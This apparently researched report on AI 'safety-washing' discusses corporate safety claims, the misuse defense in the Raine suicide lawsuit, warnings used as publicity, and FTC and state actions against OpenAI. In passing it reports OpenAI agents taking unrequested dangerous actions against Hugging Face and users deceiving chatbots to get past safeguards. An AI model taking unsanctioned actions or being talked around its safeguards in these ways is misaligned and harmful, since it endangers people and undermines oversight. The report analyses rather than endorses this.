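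Fearnley and Habli start from a common engineering definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has expanded horizontally to cover systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk, the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. It has also expanded vertically to cover milder harms to mental wellbeing, such as becoming too dependent on a chatbot.

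The argument works better for injustice than for existential risk. Killing everyone would harm human health under any definition, so engineers arguably always cared about such harms but had never built anything that could cause this one. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes people losing control over their own lives, which does go beyond the old definition. The vertical expansion also has limits. A teenager's suicide is a death, so a company can't dismiss it as something that counts only under a new, softer meaning of "safety".

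Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the broader meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall. It leads developers to consider more of the ways their products can hurt people, and makes it more important for them to specify which harms they mean. But it may also leave the word with little meaning. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

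When "safety" is defined broadly, a company can choose to work on the easiest part of it. The maker of the medicine chatbot might find that it can eliminate 90 percent of rude answers in a week, while dangerous doses would take a year to fix. If it fixes the rudeness and announces a "major safety improvement", parents will think the doses are more reliable, but the company can defend the phrase by citing published lists of AI safety topics that include offensive language.

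### Two opposite complaints

Vaintrob complains that companies pass off unbiased output as safety, and AlgoSoc that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms. Both complaints assume that attention and money are limited, so work on one danger leaves less for another. This is sometimes true, such as when a company has one safety team and must choose which danger it works on. But a scandal over biased output could also persuade the company to hire a second team.

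One reply to Vaintrob is that bias and abuse are real safety problems. A model that denies sick people treatment because of their race is dangerous in the ordinary sense. Some who make this reply also argue that anyone who wants harmless AI in the future should start by making today's AI harmless. This is plausible if the same methods will work later. Training a chatbot not to insult people may teach developers how to control its behavior in general, or only how to make it sound nice.

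The same reply works against AlgoSoc's complaint. Trying to prevent an AI-designed pandemic is safety work even if none has happened.

AI safety has no common unit like a ton of carbon, so it is hard to settle which danger deserves more work. There is no agreed way to weigh 1,000 unfair loan decisions against a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. Outsiders therefore can't prove that a company chose the wrong priority, but they can still measure many of the dangers separately.

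### The misuse defense

A company can also acknowledge harm but blame the user. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" and drew him away from people who could have helped, and that OpenAI's design choices put engagement ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT had caused the death. In a court filing quoted by Futurism, it argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI pointed out that its terms forbid users from seeking advice about suicide, according to TechSpot. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT had directed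 him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it. OpenAI also said that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats, and that it gave the court the full transcripts. A court may find that the transcripts support the company's account. Defendants also usually plead every argument available to them, so the list of misuses shouldn't be read as OpenAI's considered view of what makes a product safe.

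Some of these arguments are much weaker than others. The terms of use are little evidence that a product is safe, because a teenager in a crisis is unlikely to consult them. The word "unforeseeable" is also hard to accept, because OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

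The 100 referrals are better evidence, since they suggest a safeguard was working at least some of the time. But we would also need to know what ChatGPT said in its other replies. The claim that Raine got around the safeguards is a stronger defense if that was hard to do. OpenAI could reasonably say it had done what it could if it took expert knowledge, but not if a simple excuse was enough, because that would be a fault in the product.

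Carmakers once had a similar defense. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled for GM in a case about a fatal crash, reasoning that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if GM could foresee them. Another appeals court rejected this reasoning two years later. Since the early 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), people have been able to sue over the additional injury a defect caused in a crash, whatever caused the crash.

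The same distinction is useful for chatbots. Raine's troubles may have begun long before he used ChatGPT, as OpenAI says, but ChatGPT could still have made them better or worse. Its effect is harder to establish than a steering column's because nobody can repeat a person's life the way an engineer can repeat a crash. Courts also haven't settled whether to treat chatbots like cars. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes an April 2026 federal ruling in a related case, but that ruling was about whether two lawsuits could proceed at the same time.

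### Seat belts, roads and AI

OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to cars in *Built for broad benefit*. They say cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seat belts, traffic laws, drivers' licenses, crash testing and roads. They call for "AI resilience", meaning everything society could set up to withstand and recover from disruptions that AI causes.

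Roads and laws did make driving safer, but seat belts and crash tests concern the car itself. Carmakers installed the belts, in many cases after governments required it. A reader could easily take the comparison between cars and AI to mean that the public must adapt to AI, when the history shows that manufacturers also had to change their product.

The comparison also leaves out how long society took to adapt to cars. Americans had been driving for about seventy years when Congress passed the 1966 law, and Reese counts 737,395 road deaths between 1950 and 1967 alone. AI developers release new models every few months, so a society that adapts at the same speed would always be preparing for models that are long out of date.

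The footnote gives only part of OpenAI's position. In the same essay, Altman and Pachocki say that powerful AI must remain safe and under human control, and that the world should be able to slow its development if necessary. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* also says that making AI systems do what people intend remains critical, but that society needs more than this. The comparison would become safety-washing if OpenAI used it to avoid work that only a developer can do.

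### When users share the responsibility

Users are sometimes responsible for part of the danger. American Scientist compared the risks of different types of car and found that sports cars were dangerous partly because of who drove them. Young men made up 36 percent of sports car drivers, compared with 4 percent of minivan drivers. But imported luxury cars had the lowest risks even though their drivers were about average, so design also mattered.

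According to an article from the Cato Institute, an efficient law would make drivers bear the risk of accidents that manufacturers couldn't have prevented at a reasonable cost. But drivers don't know the legal rules, the article says, so the rules can't do much to make them careful.

How this principle applies depends on the mistake. Suppose a father enters his daughter's weight into the medicine chatbot as 40, meaning pounds, and the chatbot reads it as kilograms and recommends 2.2 times the right dose. Although he made the mistake, calling it misuse would be an excuse, because thousands of parents will do the same thing and the company could have prevented it by asking about units.

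Suppose a man pretends to be a nurse, invents a patient and spends a week extracting information about poisons from a company's chatbot. The company could stop him by making the chatbot refuse to discuss overdoses with anyone, but then real nurses couldn't get help in an emergency. The man bears most of the responsibility if the company made the deception difficult and watched for attempts. But if its advertisements say that the chatbot "can't be used to cause harm", the company has still misled people, because it knew that someone determined could succeed.

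Air bags show how manufacturers and users can share responsibility fairly. In the 1990s, critics blamed air bags for killing dozens of people, many of them children in the front seat. Safety officials told parents to reduce the danger by putting children in the back. This warning was honest because it named a specific danger and an easy way to avoid it, and because manufacturers also made air bags that inflated with less force.

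Some AI accidents involve no user. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, the company's agents were taking part in its own test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes OpenAI as saying that such agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Better-informed customers could not have prevented the attack, because no customer was using the agents.

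## Warnings of danger as publicity

Cigarette makers and carmakers played down the dangers of their products, but AI companies often say that theirs could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Critics call such warnings publicity. This accusation contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

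1. Warnings advertise power. If a model is good enough at software to break into a bank, it is probably good enough to write the bank's software.
2. Warnings make the speaker look like the responsible supplier. A hospital that has heard AI is dangerous may buy from the company that seems most worried about it.
3. Warnings lead to rules that burden rivals more than they burden the speaker.

A warning that an AI model is dangerous can also advertise its power, because the dangerous ability is often the one customers want. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, says that a model that can help make a biological weapon can usually help make vaccines too. Tobacco offers no parallel, because the cancer risk was not part of what made people buy cigarettes.

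A company that exaggerates its model's abilities is AI-washing, even if it presents those abilities as dangerous. It is safety-washing only if the company also gives a false impression of how careful it is. Lobbying for rules that hurt competitors is neither, though it may raise prices for customers.

### The tobacco method in reverse

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's method. After the Frank Statement of 1954, cigarette makers answered evidence of present harm by asking for more research, whereas AI executives talk about future catastrophes. Such talk distracts from documented problems, as AlgoSoc also complained, and suggests that only the people who build these systems can control them. Kayser-Bril, who works for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, doubts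 that the executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on the most powerful new models, while Europe was negotiating its AI Act. None of the executives who signed stopped work, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the American companies' voluntary rules.

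The sequence fits the argument, but some of the details don't. Non-profit groups organized both 2023 statements, and many academics signed them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the call for a moratorium, so they can't have broken it. If the warnings were meant to protect companies from the AI Act, they failed at first. The act that passed in 2024 kept its rules on uses such as hiring software and added new duties for the makers of the most powerful models. Europe has since postponed some of these rules, but the main argument for the delay was that the rules hurt European competitiveness.

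Kayser-Bril also says that technology companies still use the old method. In a trial in early 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. A company can therefore be alarmed about future AI and sceptical about harm from its current products. Both positions could be correct, but a company that demands strong proof of present harm and very little proof of future harm should explain why.

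### GPT-2

OpenAI set the pattern for later warnings in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing English. It released a small version but withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI said people might use it to produce fake news, spam or messages impersonating others. Newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release.

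OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version scored 6.72, so withholding the full model for the last three months can't have prevented much deception. Two graduate students had built their own copy by August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

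OpenAI's announcement advertised GPT-2's power and made the model sound more dangerous than it turned out to be. But OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, and it admitted at the time that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It may have had investors in mind, since it created a for-profit arm the next month and received a billion dollars from Microsoft in July. Still, its later conduct looks more like caution than a sales campaign. It let outsiders study the model, reported that they had found little misuse, and then released it.

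Amodei helped develop GPT-2 while at OpenAI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Some critics dismiss everything he has said since as repetition. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains of having heard the same song since 2019. But an exaggerated warning about GPT-2 is weak evidence about the dangers of models that can do far more, just as a false alarm about one drug doesn't make the next drug safe.

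### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

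Unlike most warnings, this one was about an ability that outsiders could test right away. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The institute cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

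The security firm AISLE showed small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of Anthropic's best examples, and the models recognized many of the same flaws. This suggests that Mythos was less exceptional than the announcement implied. However, AISLE had already done the hard part by picking out the right code, and a model that recognizes a flaw in a short excerpt may still miss it in a whole codebase. AISLE also sells its own AI security service, so it too had a commercial interest.

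According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be a real loss, which a company interested only in publicity would avoid, but we can't tell how large it was. The partners were also valuable potential customers, and a company short of chips would have to ration its largest model anyway.

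Anthropic's reputation for care also depends on what it does with later models. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* relays a report that the same British institute didn't get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The government replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

### An essay before a share offering

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models' abilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states.

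Critics called the essay marketing because Anthropic was preparing to go public, at a value that some reports put at $2 trillion. They also noted that Anthropic was committing to only one of the three steps on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls that step serious, but points out that allowing inspections is not the same as slowing down. Slowing down would depend on competitors and the US government.

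The timing has other explanations. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had published their reports on the Hugging Face attack two and a half weeks earlier, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. The essay could also have hurt the sale. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* says the banks might lower the price or postpone the offering. It also quotes John Coffee, a securities-law expert, who says a company limits its liability for fraud by disclosing its risks before selling shares. A warning can therefore be legally prudent even if it attracts no customers.

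The share price doesn't settle the matter, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the essay. The expected value had fallen to about 1.3 trillion dollars shortly before the sale in November, according to Mint's *How Amodei's stubbornness may become a liability for Anthropic*, but technology shares were falling generally. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of 1.5 trillion dollars, and they rose by as much as a third on the first day.

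Amodei openly tries to gain from a reputation for responsibility. He wants AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over. This confirms that safety helps Anthropic hire, but the marketing is legitimate if the practices are real.

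Heidy Khlaaf works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while paying too little attention to ordinary failures of its chatbot. Her criticism would hold even if every warning about catastrophe were true.

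### Open-weight models

The claim about burdening rivals became a public dispute in July 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, usually for much less than Anthropic charges. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions on them. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, organized a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, but Anthropic didn't.

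Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) answers that Anthropic just wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* that public fear gives the company "leverage" to get favorable regulations. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had made a similar accusation in November 2025 after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

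The technical reason for worrying about open-weight models is sound. A user who has downloaded one can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. But for the same reason, a rule that applies equally to everyone would hurt open-weight developers more. If a law requires models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, Anthropic can comply by monitoring its customers and blocking some requests. The developer of an equally capable open-weight model may be able to comply only by not releasing it. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how dangerous the model is, which we can't infer from the fact that Anthropic would profit from the rule.

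Anthropic's opponents have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Meta had released several of its own. Hindustan Times reports that many of the start-ups now criticizing Anthropic have seen it launch products that compete with existing software companies.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and Philip Morris

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how selfish and principled people can end up supporting the same law. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to meet, since the Baptists supplied a respectable argument for the ban and politicians could please both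 groups by voting for it.

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, benefited from a similar coalition. In 1999 it acknowledged the scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer, and it later supported a bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco, as did health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Its rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because it restricted advertising when Philip Morris already had about half of the American market. The bill also let cigarettes already on sale by February 2007 remain on the market, while most new products needed the FDA's permission.

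Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009. McDaniel and Malone (2005) studied Philip Morris's internal documents and concluded that the company wanted regulation to seem legitimate and responsible and to improve its position in lawsuits. But the law also banned misleading words such as "light", and the Congressional Budget Office expected it to reduce the number of underage smokers by 11 percent over ten years. Although Philip Morris was pursuing its own interests, the warning about cancer was true and the law probably did some good.

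In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's account to AI, casting the heads of AI companies as bootleggers. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares a proposed body for testing models to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driver's licenses.

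Whether such proposals are self-serving depends partly on whom they would bind. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Anthropic makes some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies affected. Amodei also repeatedly asks for lighter duties for small companies, according to Lawfare. Both points make his proposals less self-serving than a law that exempts products already on sale. The proposals could still help Anthropic against competitors that are large enough to fall under the rules but have fewer lawyers and safety staff.

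### What the companies' defenders say

Many of the warnings came before the companies had any revenue. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Amodei co-wrote a paper on how AI systems cause accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. So they didn't invent the danger to sell shares, though a person can hold a belief for years and later find that it helps their business.

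Scientists who don't work for the AI companies also fear that AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that regulation isn't enough, and wants an immediate, indefinite halt to the development of more powerful AI, a measure that no AI company would profit from. Other experts, including LeCun, think the fear of extinction is mistaken, so the companies can't claim a scientific consensus.

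Outsiders have tested and confirmed some of the abilities companies warned about, as the British institute did with Mythos. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that AI agents can take serious actions nobody asked for. Neither confirms the larger prediction that AI is likely to kill everyone.

Amodei defends his warnings by arguing that silence would be worse. In a November 2025 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said that AI companies must be open about the risks or they could repeat the mistakes of tobacco and opioid companies (Milmo, 2025, *AI firms must confront risks 'or repeat tobacco's mistakes'*). In September 2026, he said that the industry had "lied" about the risks for too long (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

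A company that knows of a danger should disclose it, as Reynolds should have done with its data on smoke. But a warning can protect the seller more than the buyer. Cigarette makers kept selling cigarettes after they admitted the danger. American packs have carried a health warning since 1966, and the companies later used it in court to argue that smokers knew the risk.

The commentator Liron Shapira does not accuse Anthropic's employees of faking their concern. He accepts that they are genuinely worried, but says that by building AI anyway they make it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports his argument and also judges the company's leaders to be sincere. Amodei answers that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian governments would build the technology instead. This prediction about rivals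 could be wrong even if he sincerely believes it.

### What a motive tells us

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence, though the warning may still be true. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can break into hospital networks. If it can, the company will say so 90 percent of the time. If it can't, the company will still claim it can 60 percent of the time, because the claim attracts attention. The company's warning then raises the chance that the model has this ability from 20 to only 27 percent. If the company had nothing to gain and gave a false alarm just 5 percent of the time, its warning would raise the chance to 82 percent.

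Suppose an independent laboratory tests the first company's model, using a test that detects the ability in 90 percent of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of those that don't. A positive result raises the chance that the model has the ability from 27 to 87 percent. The company's motive then hardly matters, and people who disagree about Amodei's character could still agree about the test.

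How governments respond to warnings about AI should depend on whether the warnings are only hype. The British politician Darren Jones, calling for a treaty on superintelligent AI, wrote that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in "either way". But if the warnings were only hype, governments might need to police advertising and would hardly need a treaty.

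### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Sincere belief and a desire for publicity often lead to the same behavior, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they would not. One such case is a warning that costs the company money. In late November 2026, after its shares had begun trading, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The shares rose about 7 percent that day, although index funds also had to buy them. A delay would be better evidence if outside evaluators had recorded the schedule beforehand and could confirm that the company had been ready to start training.

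Private documents would help too. The tobacco companies' memos were damning because they contradicted the advertisements. The charge of publicity would be stronger if an AI company warned the public about extinction while telling investors that the danger was negligible. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned the delay as a risk to investors, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement there could bring legal penalties. The prospectus doesn't show the motive for the delay, though, and internal messages about how to time a warning would be better evidence of that.

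A sincere company should also be willing to report that a danger is smaller than it feared, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Amodei, quoted in Lawfare, has written that the search for evidence must be honest enough that it could "turn up evidence of a lack of danger". A company that tests for twenty dangers and announces only the frightening results is advertising, even if those results are correct.

Finally, a company can make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. When critics accused Amodei of safety theater, he told CBS that people could already verify some of what he said and would have to wait for the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a claim about what agents could do, so it could be right even if nobody has hijacked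 the internet by September 2027. Evaluators could test the best agents of that time on a large simulated network and publish how far they got.

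## Safety claims before courts and regulators

In the United States, lawsuits over safety claims considered misleading usually come from the FTC or a state attorney general (the state's chief lawyer). They can act before a misleading claim has injured anyone, and they usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

### The FTC's three-part test

Federal law has banned deceptive business practices since 1938 but does not define them. The FTC's 1983 policy statement interprets the ban as covering any practice that meets three conditions, and courts have largely adopted this test.

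1. A statement or an omission is likely to mislead people.
2. It would mislead people who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as children or the sick, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

A true statement can fail this test if it leaves a false impression, and fine print rarely corrects that impression. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material. The test resembles this report's definition of safety-washing but is stricter on companies, because the FTC doesn't have to show that the company gained anything or should have known the claim was misleading.

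### Evidence before advertising

An advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a duty called substantiation. The FTC announced this rule in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's sunburn remedy Un-Burn. The evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of a proper test. For health and safety claims, the FTC usually expects scientific evidence that experts in the field would accept. An advertiser who mentions a particular kind of proof, such as tests by three laboratories, must have that proof.

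This rule makes false claims much easier to catch. A hospital would struggle to check a claim about the medicine chatbot, but the FTC can ask the company for the tests it relied on. If there weren't any, the claim was illegal when the company made it, even if the chatbot turns out to be safe.

In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool worked well only on academic writing and was 53 percent accurate in independent testing on ordinary text. Workado settled and agreed not to advertise the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence.

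### Where puffery ends

A company doesn't need evidence for puffery, but a slogan can become a factual claim when the company uses it alongside specific facts. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a claim that Papa John's ingredients were better when it appeared in advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

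Companies often defend phrases like "safety is our first priority" as puffery. The coal company Massey Energy used this defense after an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010. Massey had repeatedly told investors that it put safety first, and had cited an injury rate that it said was better than the industry average. In 2012 a federal court refused to dismiss the investors' lawsuit. An AI developer that publishes benchmark scores alongside a statement of its commitment to safety could also fail to get such a lawsuit dismissed.

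### Two claims put to the test

Suppose the maker of the medicine chatbot calls its new version "our safest model yet". The claim is vaguer than a score, but many reasonable customers will take it as a finding because it compares the new version with a few older ones, all of which the company has tested. They will also assume that "safest" covers dangerous doses, so the claim is misleading if the chatbot has only become less rude.

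The claim "tested under constant monitoring" leaves less room for argument. Suppose software recorded all 1,000 hours of a company's tests, but staff looked at the recordings only on weekdays. The company could say that it monitored every hour, but most people would take monitoring to mean that somebody would notice an accident in time to stop it, and nobody would have done so on a weekend. To substantiate the claim, the company needs records of who or what was watching and how quickly they could intervene.

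This second claim may not meet the third condition, because a parent choosing a chatbot may not care how the company supervises its experiments. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company can try to rebut the presumption.

A company might also argue that statements about its internal practices aren't advertising. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had issued press releases and written to universities defending conditions in its suppliers' Asian factories. The court held, by four votes to three, that these statements were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to help sell its products. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

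### Who can impose a penalty

The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It can order the company to stop, as it did with the scanner maker Evolv, and seek fines if the company breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of getting customers' money back, leaving it with a slower procedure. A company considering its first false claim therefore has little to fear from the FTC except bad publicity.

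States can often do more, because their laws allow a penalty for each violation and one marketing campaign can contain thousands. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the dangers of its pelvic mesh implants. The company was penalized $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. California sued in 2016, partly under the Unfair Competition Law that it is now using against OpenAI.

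### United States v. Philip Morris

Few courts have examined an industry's safety claims as thoroughly as the federal court that tried the tobacco companies. The US government sued them for fraud in 1999, under a racketeering law that Congress had written with organized crime in mind. The trial lasted about nine months, and 84 witnesses testified in court. Judge Gladys Kessler's opinion, issued in August 2006, ran to more than 1,600 pages.

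Kessler found that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. They had denied that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive, while designing cigarettes that delivered enough nicotine to keep people smoking. They had also misled people about light cigarettes, secondhand smoke and their marketing to teenagers, and had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She wrote that they had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

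Fraud requires intent, unlike deception under the FTC's test, and the companies said they had taken part in an honest scientific debate. Kessler rejected this defense because their private documents contradicted it. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. The government was lucky that many such documents had already come out in earlier lawsuits, especially one that Minnesota settled in 1998.

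Kessler banned words such as "light" and "low tar", ordered the companies to keep their documents on public websites, and told them to publish corrections. She couldn't take their profits. The government had asked for $280 billion, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only remedies that prevent future violations. (The companies were already paying the states about $206 billion over 25 years under the 1998 settlement.)

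Most of the delay came after the judgment.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | The government sues |
| 2004–2005 | Trial |
| 2006 | Kessler rules against the companies |
| 2009 | An appeals court upholds most of her ruling |
| 2010 | The Supreme Court declines to hear the case |
| 2017 | The companies' corrections appear in newspapers and on television |
| 2023 | The corrections appear on signs in shops |

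The companies spent several of those years disputing the wording of the corrections. In 2015 an appeals court struck out a line saying that the companies had deliberately deceived the public, because it described past conduct. The corrections therefore did not say that the companies had lied about the dangers of smoking. They told Americans that smoking kills 1,200 of them a day, which most had known for decades.

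### The states' suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that these eight states share lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages, but each state sued in its own courts. Judges could therefore reach different conclusions about the same statements.

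The states accuse OpenAI of overstating ChatGPT's safety and of building a façade of safety out of several other things. A test like the FTC's would give different results for those things.

The age rating is the easiest claim to check. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, Arizona objects that ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's App Store leads people to expect only infrequent sexual content, violence and the like. Investigators can open accounts as 13-year-olds and count how often such content appears. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research was also fairly specific, but the states might have to show that it mattered to people choosing a chatbot. OpenAI's non-profit origins may also have reassured customers, though it is hard to say exactly what those origins led them to believe.

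Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports OpenAI's reply that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The average is consistent with the charge that some of them become dependent on it. If 95 teenagers spend 8 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5 spend two hours, the average is under 14 minutes.

The eight states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. In September, Florida asked for an order before trial. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* reports that the state wants OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate and to warn users each time they log in. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) describes a narrower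 request for a ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. The narrower request is better because the broader one would stop OpenAI from advertising even real improvements, giving it less reason to make them.

Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23 and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification* reports that the state is asking for $10,000 per violation, and that its complaint opens with Altman's old remark that AI would probably end the world but produce great companies in the meantime. Executives' warnings may therefore be poor publicity, since a state can quote them to show that the company knew of the danger.

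### The FTC's investigation

The FTC sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day the eight states sued. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

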